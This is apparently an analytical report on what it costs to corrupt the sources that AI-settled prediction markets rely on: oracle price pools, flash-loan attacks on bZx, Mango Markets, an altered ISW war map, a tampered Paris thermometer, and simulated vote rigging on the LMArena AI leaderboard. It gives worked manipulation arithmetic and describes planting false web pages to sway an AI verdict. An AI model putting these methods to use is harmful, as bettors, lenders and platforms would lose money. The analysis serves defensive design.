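A web page that anyone can publish for a few dollars is like a very small trade. An AI system that accepted whichever claim appeared on the most pages would give the most influence to the evidence that costs the least to produce.

LIBOR also shows that a big prize doesn't always lead to big spending. Traders at the reporting banks emailed the colleagues who submitted the rates and asked for a high or low number, so they didn't have to overpay for anything. The cost came later, in penalties. By February 2017, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission alone had fined dealers $5.29 billion for manipulating LIBOR and other benchmarks.

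### Protection by expense and protection by law

If a platform's only defense is to make attacks expensive, an attack must cost more than the prize, so protection must grow in line with the money at stake. The economist Eric Budish applies this argument to blockchains in *Trust at Scale* (2025), using three equations from his earlier *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain*.

Bitcoin miners run computers that compete for payments by doing calculations. Anyone who controls most of the computing power can rewrite recent transactions and take back money they have already spent.

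1. Competition drives miners' profits to about zero. If the network pays F dollars an hour, miners spend about F dollars an hour on computing.
2. An attacker has to match that spending for as long as the attack takes. An attack lasting h hours costs about hF, ignoring any payments the attacker earns along the way.
3. The attack is unprofitable only if hF > V, so the network must pay more than V/h every hour.

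In a hypothetical example, if an attack lasts ten hours and could steal $1 million, the network has to pay miners more than $100,000 an hour, or about $876 million a year. If the possible theft doubles, the required payment also doubles. Budish (2023) describes the cost as growing linearly with the potential value of an attack in a draft of *Trust at Scale*.

Chicago Booth's *The High Price of Securing the Blockchain* compares this to hiring guards for a bank in a place with no police or enforceable laws. With law, protection can be much cheaper. A city doesn't need twice as many police when its bank deposits double, because the threat of prison protects the new money along with the old. Budish's 2024 draft limits the claim to blockchains in their pure form, "without implicit support from rule of law".

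A fixed penalty deters less as prizes rise, since a risk that isn't worth taking for $50,000 may be worth taking for $5 million. Fines can instead grow with the prize. If manipulators have a one in ten chance of paying a fine of ten times what they gained, the average fine equals the gain whether they took $10,000 or $10 million, and the court does about the same work in either case. But the court has to find the person behind the wallets, and that person has to have the money.

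The same logic applies to AI verdicts, except that a single verdict needs protection only until it is final, so the expense doesn't have to continue after that. The expense still has to exceed the prize, so a platform that relies on a web page has to add deposits or other costs as the stakes grow, depend on the law, or limit the stakes.

### Why spending may lag behind stakes

Large attacks are easier to notice. Suppose that each dollar spent on an attack adds $3, on average, to the penalties the attacker can expect. Every dollar of spending then costs the attacker $4 in total, and the square-root formula becomes x = √(cV/4) − c. For a prize of $1 million and a c of $10,000, the best spending falls from $90,000 to $40,000, but the chance of success falls only from 90% to 80%. The risk of detection is a stronger deterrent when prizes are small, since an attack is now not worth starting if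 the prize is less than $40,000.

The risk of prosecution may also deter people who could lose a career or a license, however large the prize. In the benchmark model, penalties and lost reputation only add to the cost of trading at a false price. The LIBOR manipulation went on for years before anyone was fined, which suggests that traders didn't expect to be caught.

A thin betting market limits the position an attacker can build, and so limits the prize. But when a thin market supplies the answer, that source is cheaper to corrupt, as in the 2022 attack on Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency exchange. The risk is greatest when a bet with a deep order book settles on a thinly traded price, because an attacker can build a large position and manipulate the price cheaply.

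Honest traders are a less reliable defense against a corrupted verdict than against a manipulated price. Better-informed traders can bet against someone who pushes a prediction market's price away from the truth, and collect when the true outcome arrives. But if someone corrupts the verdict itself, those traders lose money even though they were right. On Polymarket, the professional traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell mostly withdrew. Dai and colleagues found that in undecided Bitcoin contracts, the number of shares on offer near the current price was about 64% lower in the last ten seconds, relative to contracts whose result was already clear. In the researchers' model, Binance's traders offer some resistance by responding less to late orders once they expect manipulation, so the manipulator does best by attacking only some of the time.

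Nobody appears to have measured how attack spending changes with the money staked on an AI verdict. *The Corroboration Illusion* tested how far invented news could move an AI's forecasts, but the researchers supplied the articles themselves and had no prize to win. The value of c for a typical AI oracle is unknown, and so is whether the x/(x + c) formula has roughly the right shape.

A platform could estimate how attack spending grows with the prize by offering rewards of, say, $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000 to anyone who made its AI misjudge a test question with no real bets on it, and recording how much money and time participants used. Assigning the rewards to questions at random would keep the larger ones from consistently going to well-documented questions. Participants would not risk prosecution, so they would probably spend more than real attackers facing the same prize.

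## Costing an attack on a cryptocurrency price feed

Nobody knows what it would cost to corrupt most of the sources an AI system might read, but cryptocurrency prices are a partial exception. Some smart contracts read a token's price directly from an automated trading pool, and for the simplest kind of pool, a short formula gives what an attacker would lose by moving the price. Most oracles in commercial use take their prices from ordinary exchanges and other outside data. The formula doesn't fit these oracles exactly, but the same reasoning applies.

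### How a trading pool sets a price

A trading pool is a smart contract that holds two assets and lets anyone swap one for the other. The people who deposit the assets earn fees from the trades. In a constant-product pool, the product of the two quantities must stay the same after every trade, ignoring fees.

Suppose a pool holds 1 million tokens and $1 million. The price of a token is the dollars divided by the tokens, or $1. If someone pays in another $1 million, the pool's dollars double, so its tokens have to halve, and the buyer receives 500,000 of them. The pool now holds $2 million and 500,000 tokens, so the price is $4. The buyer has quadrupled the price but paid $1 million for tokens worth $500,000 everywhere else.

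*Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles* (Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi, 2026) gives the loss for a price change of any size. The pool starts with x₀ tokens and y₀ dollars, at a price that matches the token's true value, and an attacker wants to multiply that price by r.

1. The price has to rise by a factor of r while the product stays the same, so the pool must end up with y₀√r dollars and x₀/√r tokens.
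2. The attacker therefore pays in y₀(√r − 1) dollars.
3. In return, the attacker receives x₀(1 − 1/√r) tokens. At their true price, these are worth y₀(1 − 1/√r) dollars.
4. The attacker's loss is the difference between those two sums:

y₀(√r + 1/√r − 2)

Dividing the price by r costs the same as multiplying it by r. For a pool that starts with $1 million on the dollar side, the formulas give these results:

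| Change in price | Money the attacker pays in | Money the attacker loses |
|---|---|---|
| Up 1% | $5,000 | $25 |
| Up 10% | $49,000 | $2,300 |
| Doubled | $414,000 | $121,000 |
| Quadrupled | $1 million | $500,000 |
| Up tenfold | $2.16 million | $1.48 million |

Small price changes are very cheap to cause. For a small fractional change ε, the attacker loses about y₀ε²/4, so a change half as big costs a quarter as much. This makes bets that depend on a threshold vulnerable. If a bet pays out when a token closes at $1.10 or more and the token is trading at $1.09, the attacker needs a rise of less than 1%, which would cost about $20 in this pool. Once the price has tripled, each further increase costs less than an equal increase just before it.

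The attacker's loss goes to an arbitrageur, a trader who profits from price differences. When the pool's price reaches $4, the arbitrageur can buy 500,000 tokens elsewhere for $500,000 and sell them to the pool for $1 million. This brings the price back to $1 and earns the arbitrageur $500,000, exactly what the attacker lost.

The formula assumes that this happens before the attacker can trade back. If the attacker first sells the 500,000 tokens back to the pool, they recover the $1 million minus fees. At a fee of 0.3% per trade, the round trip costs a few thousand dollars instead of $500,000. A contract that reads the pool's price between the two trades has far less protection than the table implies.

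Fees make the attacker's trades more expensive, but Müller and colleagues point out that fees also discourage arbitrageurs from correcting small distortions, because the profit has to exceed the fee.

### Flash loans

An attacker who quadruples the price in the example loses at most $500,000 but needs $1 million to start. Flash loans have largely removed that requirement, which might once have looked like a useful barrier.

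A transaction on a blockchain like Ethereum can contain many steps, and either all of them take effect or none do. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit*, explain how this makes possible a new kind of loan, the flash loan, which the borrower takes out, uses and repays within a single transaction. If the repayment fails, the whole transaction fails and the loan never takes effect. The lender runs no risk of default, so it asks for no collateral and doesn't need to know who the borrower is.

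In September 2020, the lending platform Aave had more than $1 billion available for flash loans and charged a 0.09% fee, or $900 on a loan of $1 million. Most borrowers used the loans for legitimate purposes such as arbitrage. For an attacker, however, a flash loan replaces the amount in the table's middle column with a small fee. The attacker still takes the loss in the right-hand column unless they can reverse the trade in time or make someone else pay.

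### The bZx attacks

Attackers used flash loans this way in February 2020 against the lending platform bZx. The amounts below are in ETH, Ethereum's currency, which was worth about $283 on the day of the second attack.

That attack, on February 18, was aimed at bZx's price oracle. The platform valued a token called sUSD, designed to be worth a dollar, by its price on two exchanges, Uniswap and Kyber. One ETH normally bought about 268 sUSD. Qin and colleagues reconstructed what the attacker did in one transaction:

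1. The attacker took out a flash loan of 7,500 ETH.
2. They spent 540 ETH on sUSD at Uniswap and 360 ETH at Kyber, which raised its price on both exchanges to about two and a half times the market level.
3. They spent another 3,518 ETH on sUSD from a third source, where the price hadn't moved.
4. They gave bZx all 1.1 million sUSD as collateral and borrowed 6,799 ETH against it. At the true price, bZx would have lent only about 2,730 ETH.
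5. They repaid the flash loan, abandoned the collateral and kept 2,381 ETH.

The formula fits the Uniswap part well. The pool held about 880 ETH, so adding 540 should have multiplied the price by 2.6, and it did, at a loss of about 205 ETH. Across all the purchases, the attacker overpaid for sUSD by about 319 ETH, or $90,000, which was the cost of corruption. The prize was about 2,700 ETH, the amount by which the loan exceeded the true value of the collateral. The difference was the attacker's profit. The attacker needed almost no money of their own, since the transaction fee was $119.

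Three days earlier, an attacker had made bZx's lenders pay most of the cost of moving a price. bZx let customers make bets with borrowed money. The attacker put up 1,300 ETH from a flash loan for a bet five times that size, and bZx added about 4,338 ETH of its lenders' money. bZx then spent all of this on WBTC, a token that tracks Bitcoin, in a Uniswap pool that held only 2,818 ETH. The price of WBTC in the pool rose ninefold. The attacker, who had already borrowed 112 WBTC elsewhere, sold it into the same pool at the inflated price.

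That ninefold rise cost about 3,760 ETH by the formula, but the attacker paid only the 1,300 ETH stake. Qin and colleagues estimate that the lenders lost about 2,331 ETH and that the attacker eventually made a profit of 1,194 ETH. bZx's code included a check that would have blocked the trade, but it didn't run properly.

Both attackers could have taken much more. When Qin and colleagues repeated the second attack on a private copy of the blockchain with better-chosen amounts, it made 4,167 ETH and would still have fit within the transaction limits of the time. A designer who estimated the most an attacker could take from what past attackers took would have underestimated it.

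### Mango Markets

The 2022 attack on Mango Markets was far larger and needed no flash loan. Mango was an exchange on the Solana blockchain that let users borrow other people's deposits against the value of their own accounts. Its token, MNGO, traded at about 4 cents. Mango's oracle valued the token by averaging its prices on three outside exchanges.

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the trader responsible, Avraham Eisenberg. Most of the figures come from the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2023) and the SEC's *Complaint* (2023). These are allegations, although Eisenberg publicly acknowledged the trades and called them a legal "highly profitable trading strategy."

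Eisenberg opened two anonymous accounts on Mango and put $5 million into each. One account then sold futures contracts on 488 million MNGO tokens to the other, a position worth about $19 million. Because Eisenberg took both sides himself, no order book limited its size. If the token's price rose, the buying account would gain and the selling account would lose, but the seller could lose only its $5 million deposit.

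On the evening of October 11, he began buying MNGO on the three exchanges that fed the oracle. In about 20 minutes he bought a little over 4.5 million tokens, less than 1% of those in circulation. The price reached 13 cents on one exchange, 45 cents on another and 91 cents on the third. Mango's own price rose to 54 cents. (Taking the middle price instead of the average would have given 45 cents, which was still more than ten times too high.)

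| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Deposits in the two accounts | $10 million |
| MNGO tokens bought | about $4 million at the very most |
| Value of the winning futures position | from $19 million to over $200 million |
| Withdrawn from Mango | $114 million (CFTC) or $116 million (SEC) |
| Returned two days or more later | about $67 million |
| Kept | about $47 million |

The complaints don't give the total cost of the tokens. The $4 million in the table assumes that he paid the highest recorded price, 91 cents, for every token, and the true figure is probably much lower. On the exchange where the price reached 45 cents, he paid about $75,000 for more than a million tokens. If $75,000 of buying had raised the price as much in a constant-product pool, the pool would have started with only about $32,000 on the dollar side. In the days before the attack, traders on that exchange traded an average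 of about 120,000 MNGO an hour, worth less than $5,000.

Mango then let Eisenberg borrow against the inflated futures, and he withdrew nearly everything the platform had available to lend. When he stopped buying, MNGO fell to about 2 cents, leaving Mango with nearly worthless collateral. He offered to return part of the money if Mango agreed not to pursue a criminal investigation. Holders of MNGO, who governed the platform, voted to accept.

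Eisenberg seems to have understood that the outcome depended on market depth. The CFTC quotes messages he reportedly sent six days before the attack about a plan that might lead to a "9 figure payday." He warned that "there's a bit unknown about how much hidden liquidity steps in," meaning that other traders might sell him so much MNGO that he couldn't push the price up.

### The criminal case

The agreement with Mango's token holders didn't bind prosecutors. Police arrested Eisenberg in December 2022, and in 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian acquitted him of wire fraud and vacated the other two convictions. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reported that this left the Justice Department to decide whether to retry him on those two charges.

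The wire fraud charge required a false statement, and the judge found none. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, he reasoned that Mango had no terms of service, its "borrow" button didn't commit anyone to repay, and the platform calculated the value of the collateral itself. Prosecutors have appealed, arguing in a brief filed on December 22, 2025, that the word "borrow" implies repayment and that Mango's user guide set out borrowers' obligations. The appeal appears to be the latest reported step in the case.

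The case suggests that a designer shouldn't rely too much on the threat of prison. Eisenberg publicly defended his trades within days of the attack, and prosecutors still haven't secured a lasting conviction for it. His main defense was that the platform's code allowed what he did. The law firm WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the court didn't accept this defense for his trades on the other exchanges, and judged those by their effect on the wider market. By the same logic, someone who corrupts a source to win a bet may be breaking the law even if the betting platform has no rule against it. Someone who plants a false article has also made a false statement, which the judge said Eisenberg had not done.

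### Time-weighted average prices

A common defense is to use the average price over a period, such as 30 minutes, instead of the price at one moment. Polymarket used a 60-second average when it changed its Bitcoin contracts.

An average makes flash loans much less useful, because the borrower has to repay within one transaction and the price has to stay distorted for longer than that. The attacker needs real capital, and arbitrageurs have time to act. Ethereum adds a block of transactions about every 12 seconds, so a 30-minute average covers 150 blocks. Suppose an attacker wants to raise that average by 10% in the $1 million pool, and arbitrageurs correct the price after every block. There are two obvious ways to do it:

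- The attacker can distort a single block. The price in that block has to be 16 times its true level, which requires $3 million and loses $2.25 million.
- The attacker can hold the price 10% too high for the full 30 minutes. This means losing about $2,300 in each of 150 blocks, or about $341,000 in total.

The second way is cheaper, but it still costs 150 times as much as distorting the price at one moment. For small distortions like this one, the cost rises in proportion to the length of the averaging period. These are rough estimates. Müller and colleagues define the cost of keeping a price distorted for a given number of blocks, but leave exact results for future work.

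In a thin market, an attack may still be cheap even if averaging the price makes it 150 times as expensive. With $10,000 in the pool instead of $1 million, the attack costs about $3,400. A 30-minute average might not have protected Mango either, because its lending pool was so large compared with the trading in MNGO. If MNGO traded at 54 cents for 20 minutes and 4 cents for 40 minutes, even its one-hour average would be about 21 cents, five times the true price. Eisenberg would have had to keep the price up for longer, though, which would have given other traders more time to sell.

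The calculation also depends on arbitrageurs correcting the price after every block. If a token trades in only one pool, or fees make small corrections unprofitable, the distorted price may stay in place, and the attacker pays once instead of 150 times. Some blockchains limit how many transactions can use the same pool in a short time, which can slow arbitrageurs down. Someone who controls two consecutive blocks can shut arbitrageurs out by distorting the price at the end of the first block and trading back at the start of the second, which reduces the $2.25 million loss to little more than trading fees.

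Even without an attack, an average price can be wrong because it is slow to change. If a token's price suddenly halves from $1 to 50 cents, a 30-minute average is still about 83 cents ten minutes later. A lender that requires $1.50 of collateral for every $1 it lends would then offer about 56 cents against a token worth 50 cents. Borrowers could take the loan, abandon the token and make about 6 cents on each one. A longer average makes manipulation more expensive but worsens this problem.

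### Depth and the money that relies on it

The formula does not include the amount of money that depends on the price. An attacker who raises the price by 10% in the $1 million pool loses about $2,300, whether $10,000 or $100 million depends on the result. For that loss to reach $1 million, the pool would need about $440 million on the dollar side. Under Müller and colleagues' safety test, distorting a price should cost far more than anyone could gain from it. A platform that passes this test today can fail it next month because more people have placed bets, even if the price feed has not changed.

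Popular tokens tend to have deeper markets, so the cost of an attack often rises with the money at stake, but nothing guarantees this. People who deposit assets in a pool can usually withdraw them when they like, which reduces its depth, and they have no duty to consider who relies on the pool's price. On Mango, one trader created a position on 488 million tokens and needed to buy fewer than 5 million to move the price.

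Qin and colleagues cite more than $100 million in losses from flash-loan attacks after the bZx incidents. Kota's total for 2022 is over $400 million from 41 oracle attacks. If that includes Mango, as it presumably does, one attack accounted for more than a quarter of the losses, and the other 40 averaged about $7 million. Neither total is recent enough to show how common these attacks are in 2026. The totals also overlap, because some attackers use flash loans to manipulate oracles, so adding them would count some losses twice.

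Using an AI system to read the price wouldn't make the market any deeper. If a bet depended on the price of MNGO at 6:45 p.m. on October 11, a model that looked it up would have found a price at which real trades had taken place. A capable model might notice that the token had risen more than tenfold in 20 minutes and suspect manipulation, but that would help only if the rules of the bet allowed it to disregard the published price.

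### Why web pages lack this protection

Anyone can calculate the cost of attacking the price feed from y₀, which is public. A web page has no equivalent number, and it has no arbitrageurs. When somebody quadruples the price in the $1 million pool, the first trader to correct it can make up to $500,000 within seconds at the attacker's expense, and this reward grows with the size of the distortion.

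The money spent on a false article goes to a writer or a web host, and correcting the article usually earns nothing. People who hold the shares that should win in a bet have a reason to object, but only to get what they were already owed. They also have to notice the article and persuade an editor or a search engine to act before the verdict is final.

An attacker who wants to keep a pool's price too high has to keep paying for as long as arbitrageurs correct it, whereas a false web page costs almost nothing to leave online. The attacker can therefore publish the page weeks before the verdict and reuse it for the next bet on the same subject.

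## Costing an attack on a named map, sensor, reporter or leaderboard

Most bets settle on a map, a weather station, a news report or a ranking rather than the price in a trading pool, and no formula gives the cost of corrupting such a source. The best evidence of that cost comes from a few known incidents and, for one AI leaderboard, from experiments. No AI settled the bets in these incidents, but an AI following the same rules would have relied on the same map and thermometer.

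### The map of Myrnohrad

In November 2025, Polymarket traders bet on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by November 15. The contract depended on a single street intersection, according to the rules reproduced by Struct, a site that republishes Polymarket's data. It paid Yes if any part of the intersection was red by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on the map published by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank. A map from the Ukrainian project DeepState would count only if ISW's map became unavailable.

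The intersection turned red, although nothing else indicated that Russian troops had reached it. The bet paid Yes, and then the red disappeared.

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) confirmed the false edit in its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025). ISW calls the edit "unauthorized and unapproved," dates it to the night of November 15–16, and says it was gone before the next day's work began. In the statement, ISW apologizes but does not mention betting.

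Other parts of the story are less certain:

- **The time of the edit.** 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* puts the false advance just before 10:48 UTC on November 15. That was 5:48 a.m. in Washington, many hours before the night ISW named. ISW's timing fits the betting deadline better.
- **The staff member.** Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reported that on November 18 ISW removed a researcher's name from its website and from the map's credits. An unnamed source told the magazine that ISW had fired the staff member. ISW did not confirm this.
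- **The motive.** No public evidence appears to connect the researcher to a bet. The suspicion rests on the timing.

The amount at stake is also unclear. Responsible Statecraft wrote that users had put $1.3 million into the market, but The New Voice of Ukraine's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout* (2025) describes that figure as trading volume. Struct lists only $289,000 in volume from 576 traders for the November 15 contract. The larger figure may include contracts on the same town with other deadlines. The headline of Nasha Niva's *Institute for the Study of War Employee Edited Combat Map* (2025) presents the $1.3 million as someone's profit, which is almost certainly wrong.

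Press reports put the best return at 33,000%, or 330 times the stake, which implies a price of about 0.3 cents a share. At that price, $100 would buy about 33,000 shares, if other traders were offering that many. The winners' total profit is unknown.

Changing the map took little work for someone who could already edit it. The main cost was the risk of losing a job. Suppose, with invented figures, that a map editor would lose $40,000 in pay if fired and expects a 50% chance of being caught. A bribe would have to exceed $20,000. That might be too much for a contract as small as this one, but Responsible Statecraft notes that similar markets on Ukrainian battles have reached $5 million. The editor would risk the same $40,000 in either case, so the bribe needed would hardly depend on the size of the market.

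### Why the rule about errors didn't help

The contract's rules excluded "temporary glitches or errors in the map." But they also treated any capture as final, so Yes would still win if Ukraine retook the intersection an hour later. A red patch that appeared at night and vanished by morning could be a mistake or a brief advance, and only ISW knew which. ISW published its statement on November 17, after the bet had paid.

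Traders thought the exception was unlikely to apply. In the last trades that Struct lists, Yes shares sold for between 99.6 and 99.9 cents. One trader paid about $10,200 for 10,211 of them, for a profit of about $10. Others bought No shares at a tenth of a cent each, which would have paid a thousand times their cost if the false edit had been disregarded.

ISW has since begun putting a note on the map while staff are editing it and another when the day's version is final. According to Nasha Niva, Polymarket also began to require that a captured area stay marked through the next full cycle of daily updates. That rule would have defeated the November edit, which by ISW's account didn't last until morning. It would help less if ISW's own staff believed a false mark was correct, for example because someone had sent them a convincing fake video.

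A later contract on the whole of Myrnohrad still used the ISW map as its primary source, although ISW told 404 Media that it "strenuously objects" to the use of its maps for betting. DeepState, the backup source, has objected too. Meduza's *Ukrainian war-tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* (2025) reports that a tool for Polymarket traders displayed DeepState's map without permission and removed it after DeepState complained. By Meduza's count, Polymarket had nearly 100 open bets on the war in mid-November, with almost $100 million at stake. Neither mapmaker receives any of that money to spend on security.

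Traders have also questioned an earlier edit. On October 29, shortly before another bet settled, ISW's map showed Russia in control of a railway in the city of Kupiansk, while the maps from DeepState and Liveuamap did not. This is weak evidence of cheating, because honest mapmakers often disagree about a front line and people who have just lost money are quick to suspect fraud.

### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport

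Polymarket also offers daily bets on the highest temperature in Paris. Until April 2026, they settled on the reading from a single sensor near the edge of Charles de Gaulle airport, according to *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* (Mealha, 2026). The sensor belongs to Météo-France, the national weather service.

On April 6, after an afternoon at around 18°C, the temperature reading jumped by about 4°C at roughly 7 p.m. and then fell back. The same thing happened on April 15. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the temperature that day had fallen from a late-afternoon high of 18.8°C to 16.9°C when it jumped to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. The recorded humidity dropped sharply at about the same time.

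The two days' contracts attracted about $1.4 million in combined bets, and betting on each was more than double the usual level for a Paris temperature contract that month. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reported that one trader staked $119 on the April 15 contract, at just over half a cent per share, and made a profit of $21,398. The trader had bet against 18°C being the day's high, so the bet would win if the sensor recorded a new high in any other band.

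DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* reported other winners. One account, less than a month old, staked $735 on April 6 and won nearly $14,000, plus another $2,200 from a related bet. Another account turned $500 into more than $3,000 on April 15. The $21,398 and $14,000 wins total about $35,000, and all four wins total about $40,000. However, reports about April 6 differ. Mealha puts one user's profit that day at almost €30,000, which would make it the largest of these wins.

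The circumstantial evidence of tampering is strong. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other weather station in the area recorded the April 15 spike, and that the winning $119 bet was 20 times the trader's usual stake. The trader later deleted the account. Météo-France inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering with an automated data system, citing "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as the readings.

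Nobody has established who did it or how. Members of weather forums suggested a lighter or a battery-powered hair dryer. If they were right, the equipment cost less than $100, and the risk of punishment was nearly the only deterrent. With a gain of $21,398 and a one in ten chance of being caught, the attempt would be worthwhile unless the punishment was at least as bad as losing about $214,000. Some of the winners may have had nothing to do with the tampering. A trader who noticed the first spike might have placed a few cheap bets in case of another.

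### Nine days between the spikes

Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that amateurs from Infoclimat, a French weather association, flagged the first spike within hours, at about 9:30 that evening. Bets were still settled on the sensor's readings after that, and nine days later there was another spike.

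On April 19, Polymarket switched to a sensor at another airport, Paris–Le Bourget, but did not cancel the earlier contracts or refund the losers. The bets still relied on one station, so the change helped mostly by moving them away from a sensor that someone had apparently already found a way to manipulate.

The investigation was still open at the end of August, according to Claims Journal's *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to a Weather App Near You* (2026). Météo-France had referred the case to police and prosecutors, and no arrest appears to have followed.

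After changing stations, Kalshi agreed in August to have The Weather Company check observations before they are used to settle bets. The company compares each reading with nearby stations and weather models, and screens out physically implausible values. Its data include readings from more than 400,000 personal weather stations. A jump of 5°C at one airport and nowhere else would very likely fail such a check. A false rise of half a degree would be much harder to catch, because neighboring stations often differ by that much. It would still be enough to change which bet wins when the temperature is close to the boundary between two bets.

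The money staked on these readings is growing. Kalshi told Bloomberg, whose article Claims Journal republished, that trading in its weather and climate contracts was up 500% on a year earlier and on course for $1.1 billion a year. Farmers and small businesses use some of these contracts as insurance.

The sensor at Charles de Gaulle also shows why a platform can't count all the money that depends on a source. Ruben Hallali, one of the people who reported the false readings, is a meteorologist whose company certifies weather data for insurance policies that pay automatically when a reading passes a set level. He was watching the station because clients there held such policies. A false temperature could have triggered insurance payments that never appeared in Polymarket's figures. The harm could also extend beyond money, since pilots and air traffic controllers use the same readings for takeoffs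 and landings.

The Paris case complicates a distinction drawn in the research on Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts. Heid (2026), in *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design*, reports the researchers' view that financial bets are unusual because traders can buy and sell the asset that decides the outcome, which bettors on an election or a football match can't do. Weather contracts settle on a thermometer reading. Nobody can trade the temperature, but someone standing next to the thermometer may have more control over the result than a Bitcoin trader with $1.7 million.

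### Threats against a reporter

An attacker who can't tamper with a map or a sensor may try to frighten the person who writes the record. According to Insurance Journal, Emanuel Fabian, a reporter for the *Times of Israel*, says that people who had bet on Polymarket threatened him in March 2026 to get him to change a story about a missile strike outside Jerusalem. There is no sign that the threats worked.

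Pressing a reporter differs from the other two attacks in who has a reason to try it. In Myrnohrad and Paris, the suspicious winners bought very cheap shares before the record changed. The people pressing a reporter may have bet honestly, perhaps at high prices, before learning that a published story would cost them their stake. A trader with $10,000 of shares about to become worthless can gain $10,000 from a correction without buying more. The number of such traders grows with the size of the market, and any of them can message the reporter at almost no cost.

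The reporter gains no money from standing firm. But accuracy is a reporter's job and a false correction could end a career, so reporters don't behave like the defender in the contest described earlier, who has little at stake, spends little and usually loses. That protection depends on the person, though. A freelance writer at a small local website may have no editor, lawyer or security staff to turn to, and a bet on an obscure event may depend on such a writer.

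A correction made under threat would also be hard to recognize, because newspapers often revise early reports of missile strikes, usually for good reasons. Hall's proposal to fix the model and prompt before betting opens wouldn't help, because the model would read a genuine article on the newspaper's own website, by a reporter with a good record.

An estimate of what it would cost to corrupt a news source should include coercing its author, as well as hacking the site or placing a false story. Someone who sends a threat mainly risks prosecution, and that risk is small if the sender is anonymous and lives in another country.

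### Votes on an AI leaderboard

Polymarket and Kalshi have both offered bets on which company's AI model would rank first on LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, on a given date. LMArena shows a visitor two answers to the same question from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a rating for each model.

The ratings work much like those of chess players. If model A has a rating of R₁ and model B a rating of R₂, the expected chance that A wins a vote is

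1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

A model with a 10-point lead over another should win about 51.4% of the time. The best models are often only a few points apart, so a small change in their share of wins can reverse their order.

As a simplified example, suppose a model has won 5,000 of 10,000 votes against opponents of equal strength, and someone adds k false wins. To gain about 10 points, the model has to reach a win rate of 51.4%, so (5,000 + k)/(10,000 + k) = 0.514, which gives a k of about 290. If the model already had 100,000 votes, the same gain would take about 2,900 false wins. The number needed rises with the number of honest votes, so a newly added model is the easiest to promote. It doesn't depend on how much money is bet on the ranking.

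Two groups of researchers tested such attacks in 2025, and both did so in simulations, without casting false votes on the live site.

- Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, used about 1.7 million past votes. With more than 190 models on the site, any one of them appeared in only about 1% of comparisons, so an attacker who waited for a favored model to appear would waste most of their time. But the ratings are linked, and a vote between two other models can also shift the favorite's position. By using those votes too, the researchers could raise a model's rank with only hundreds of false votes.
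- Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, showed that hiding the models' names gave little protection. They could tell which model had written an answer more than 95% of the time. They estimated that about a thousand votes would be enough to change the leaderboard if the site had no defenses against bots.

At a hypothetical 25 cents per false vote, a thousand votes would cost $250. Defenses can raise that price by limiting how often one person can vote, blocking automated visitors and discarding suspicious voting patterns. Huang and colleagues worked with the site's developers on such measures and found that they made attacks substantially more expensive. Both papers' figures describe the site in early 2025, so they are a poor guide to what an attack would cost now.

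First place may be worth far more in publicity and sales to the companies on the leaderboard than any bet. These companies also have the money and engineers to get past defenses that would stop an ordinary gambler.

### What the known cases cost and paid

| Case | Money staked | Likely cost of interference | Known gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myrnohrad map, November 2025 | $289,000 to $1.3 million in trading volume | A few minutes' work for someone with access, and possibly a job | Up to 330 times the stake; total unknown |
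| Paris sensor, April 6, 2026 | About $1.4 million, both days together | Probably under $100 in equipment, plus the risk of punishment | About $16,000 for one account by DL News' figures; almost €30,000 for one user by Mealha's |
| Paris sensor, April 15, 2026 | Included above | The same | About $24,000 for two accounts |
| Threats to Fabian, March 2026 | Unconfirmed | A few messages, plus the risk of punishment | None known |
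| LMArena votes, 2025 simulations | None | Hundreds of votes, or about a thousand | None |

The incidents show that interfering with a named source can cost very little compared with the money that depends on it. But people heard about these cases because they were unusual, so we can't infer from them how often this happens or whether attackers spend more when the prize is larger.

Myrnohrad and Paris make good news stories because in both cases somebody won more than a hundred times their stake on an outcome that looked nearly impossible, and the record then returned to normal. A trader who bought shares at 40 cents and then nudged a thermometer by half a degree would have made a less remarkable profit from a believable reading, and probably nobody would have noticed.

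Suppose there are 1,000 attacks. In 900 of them, the false outcome is plausible, and outsiders notice 1% of those, or nine. In the other 100, it is a long shot, and outsiders notice half, or 50. Long shots would then make up 85% of the known cases but only 10% of the attacks. Someone who studied only the known cases would wrongly conclude that attackers favor tiny stakes and enormous returns.

Failed attempts are even less visible. If the sensor's reading at Charles de Gaulle had risen by 1°C without changing the result, there would have been no big winner to investigate. The known cases therefore make attacks look more reliable than they are. They also probably leave out the most expensive attacks, since someone who pays a large bribe can expect more discretion.

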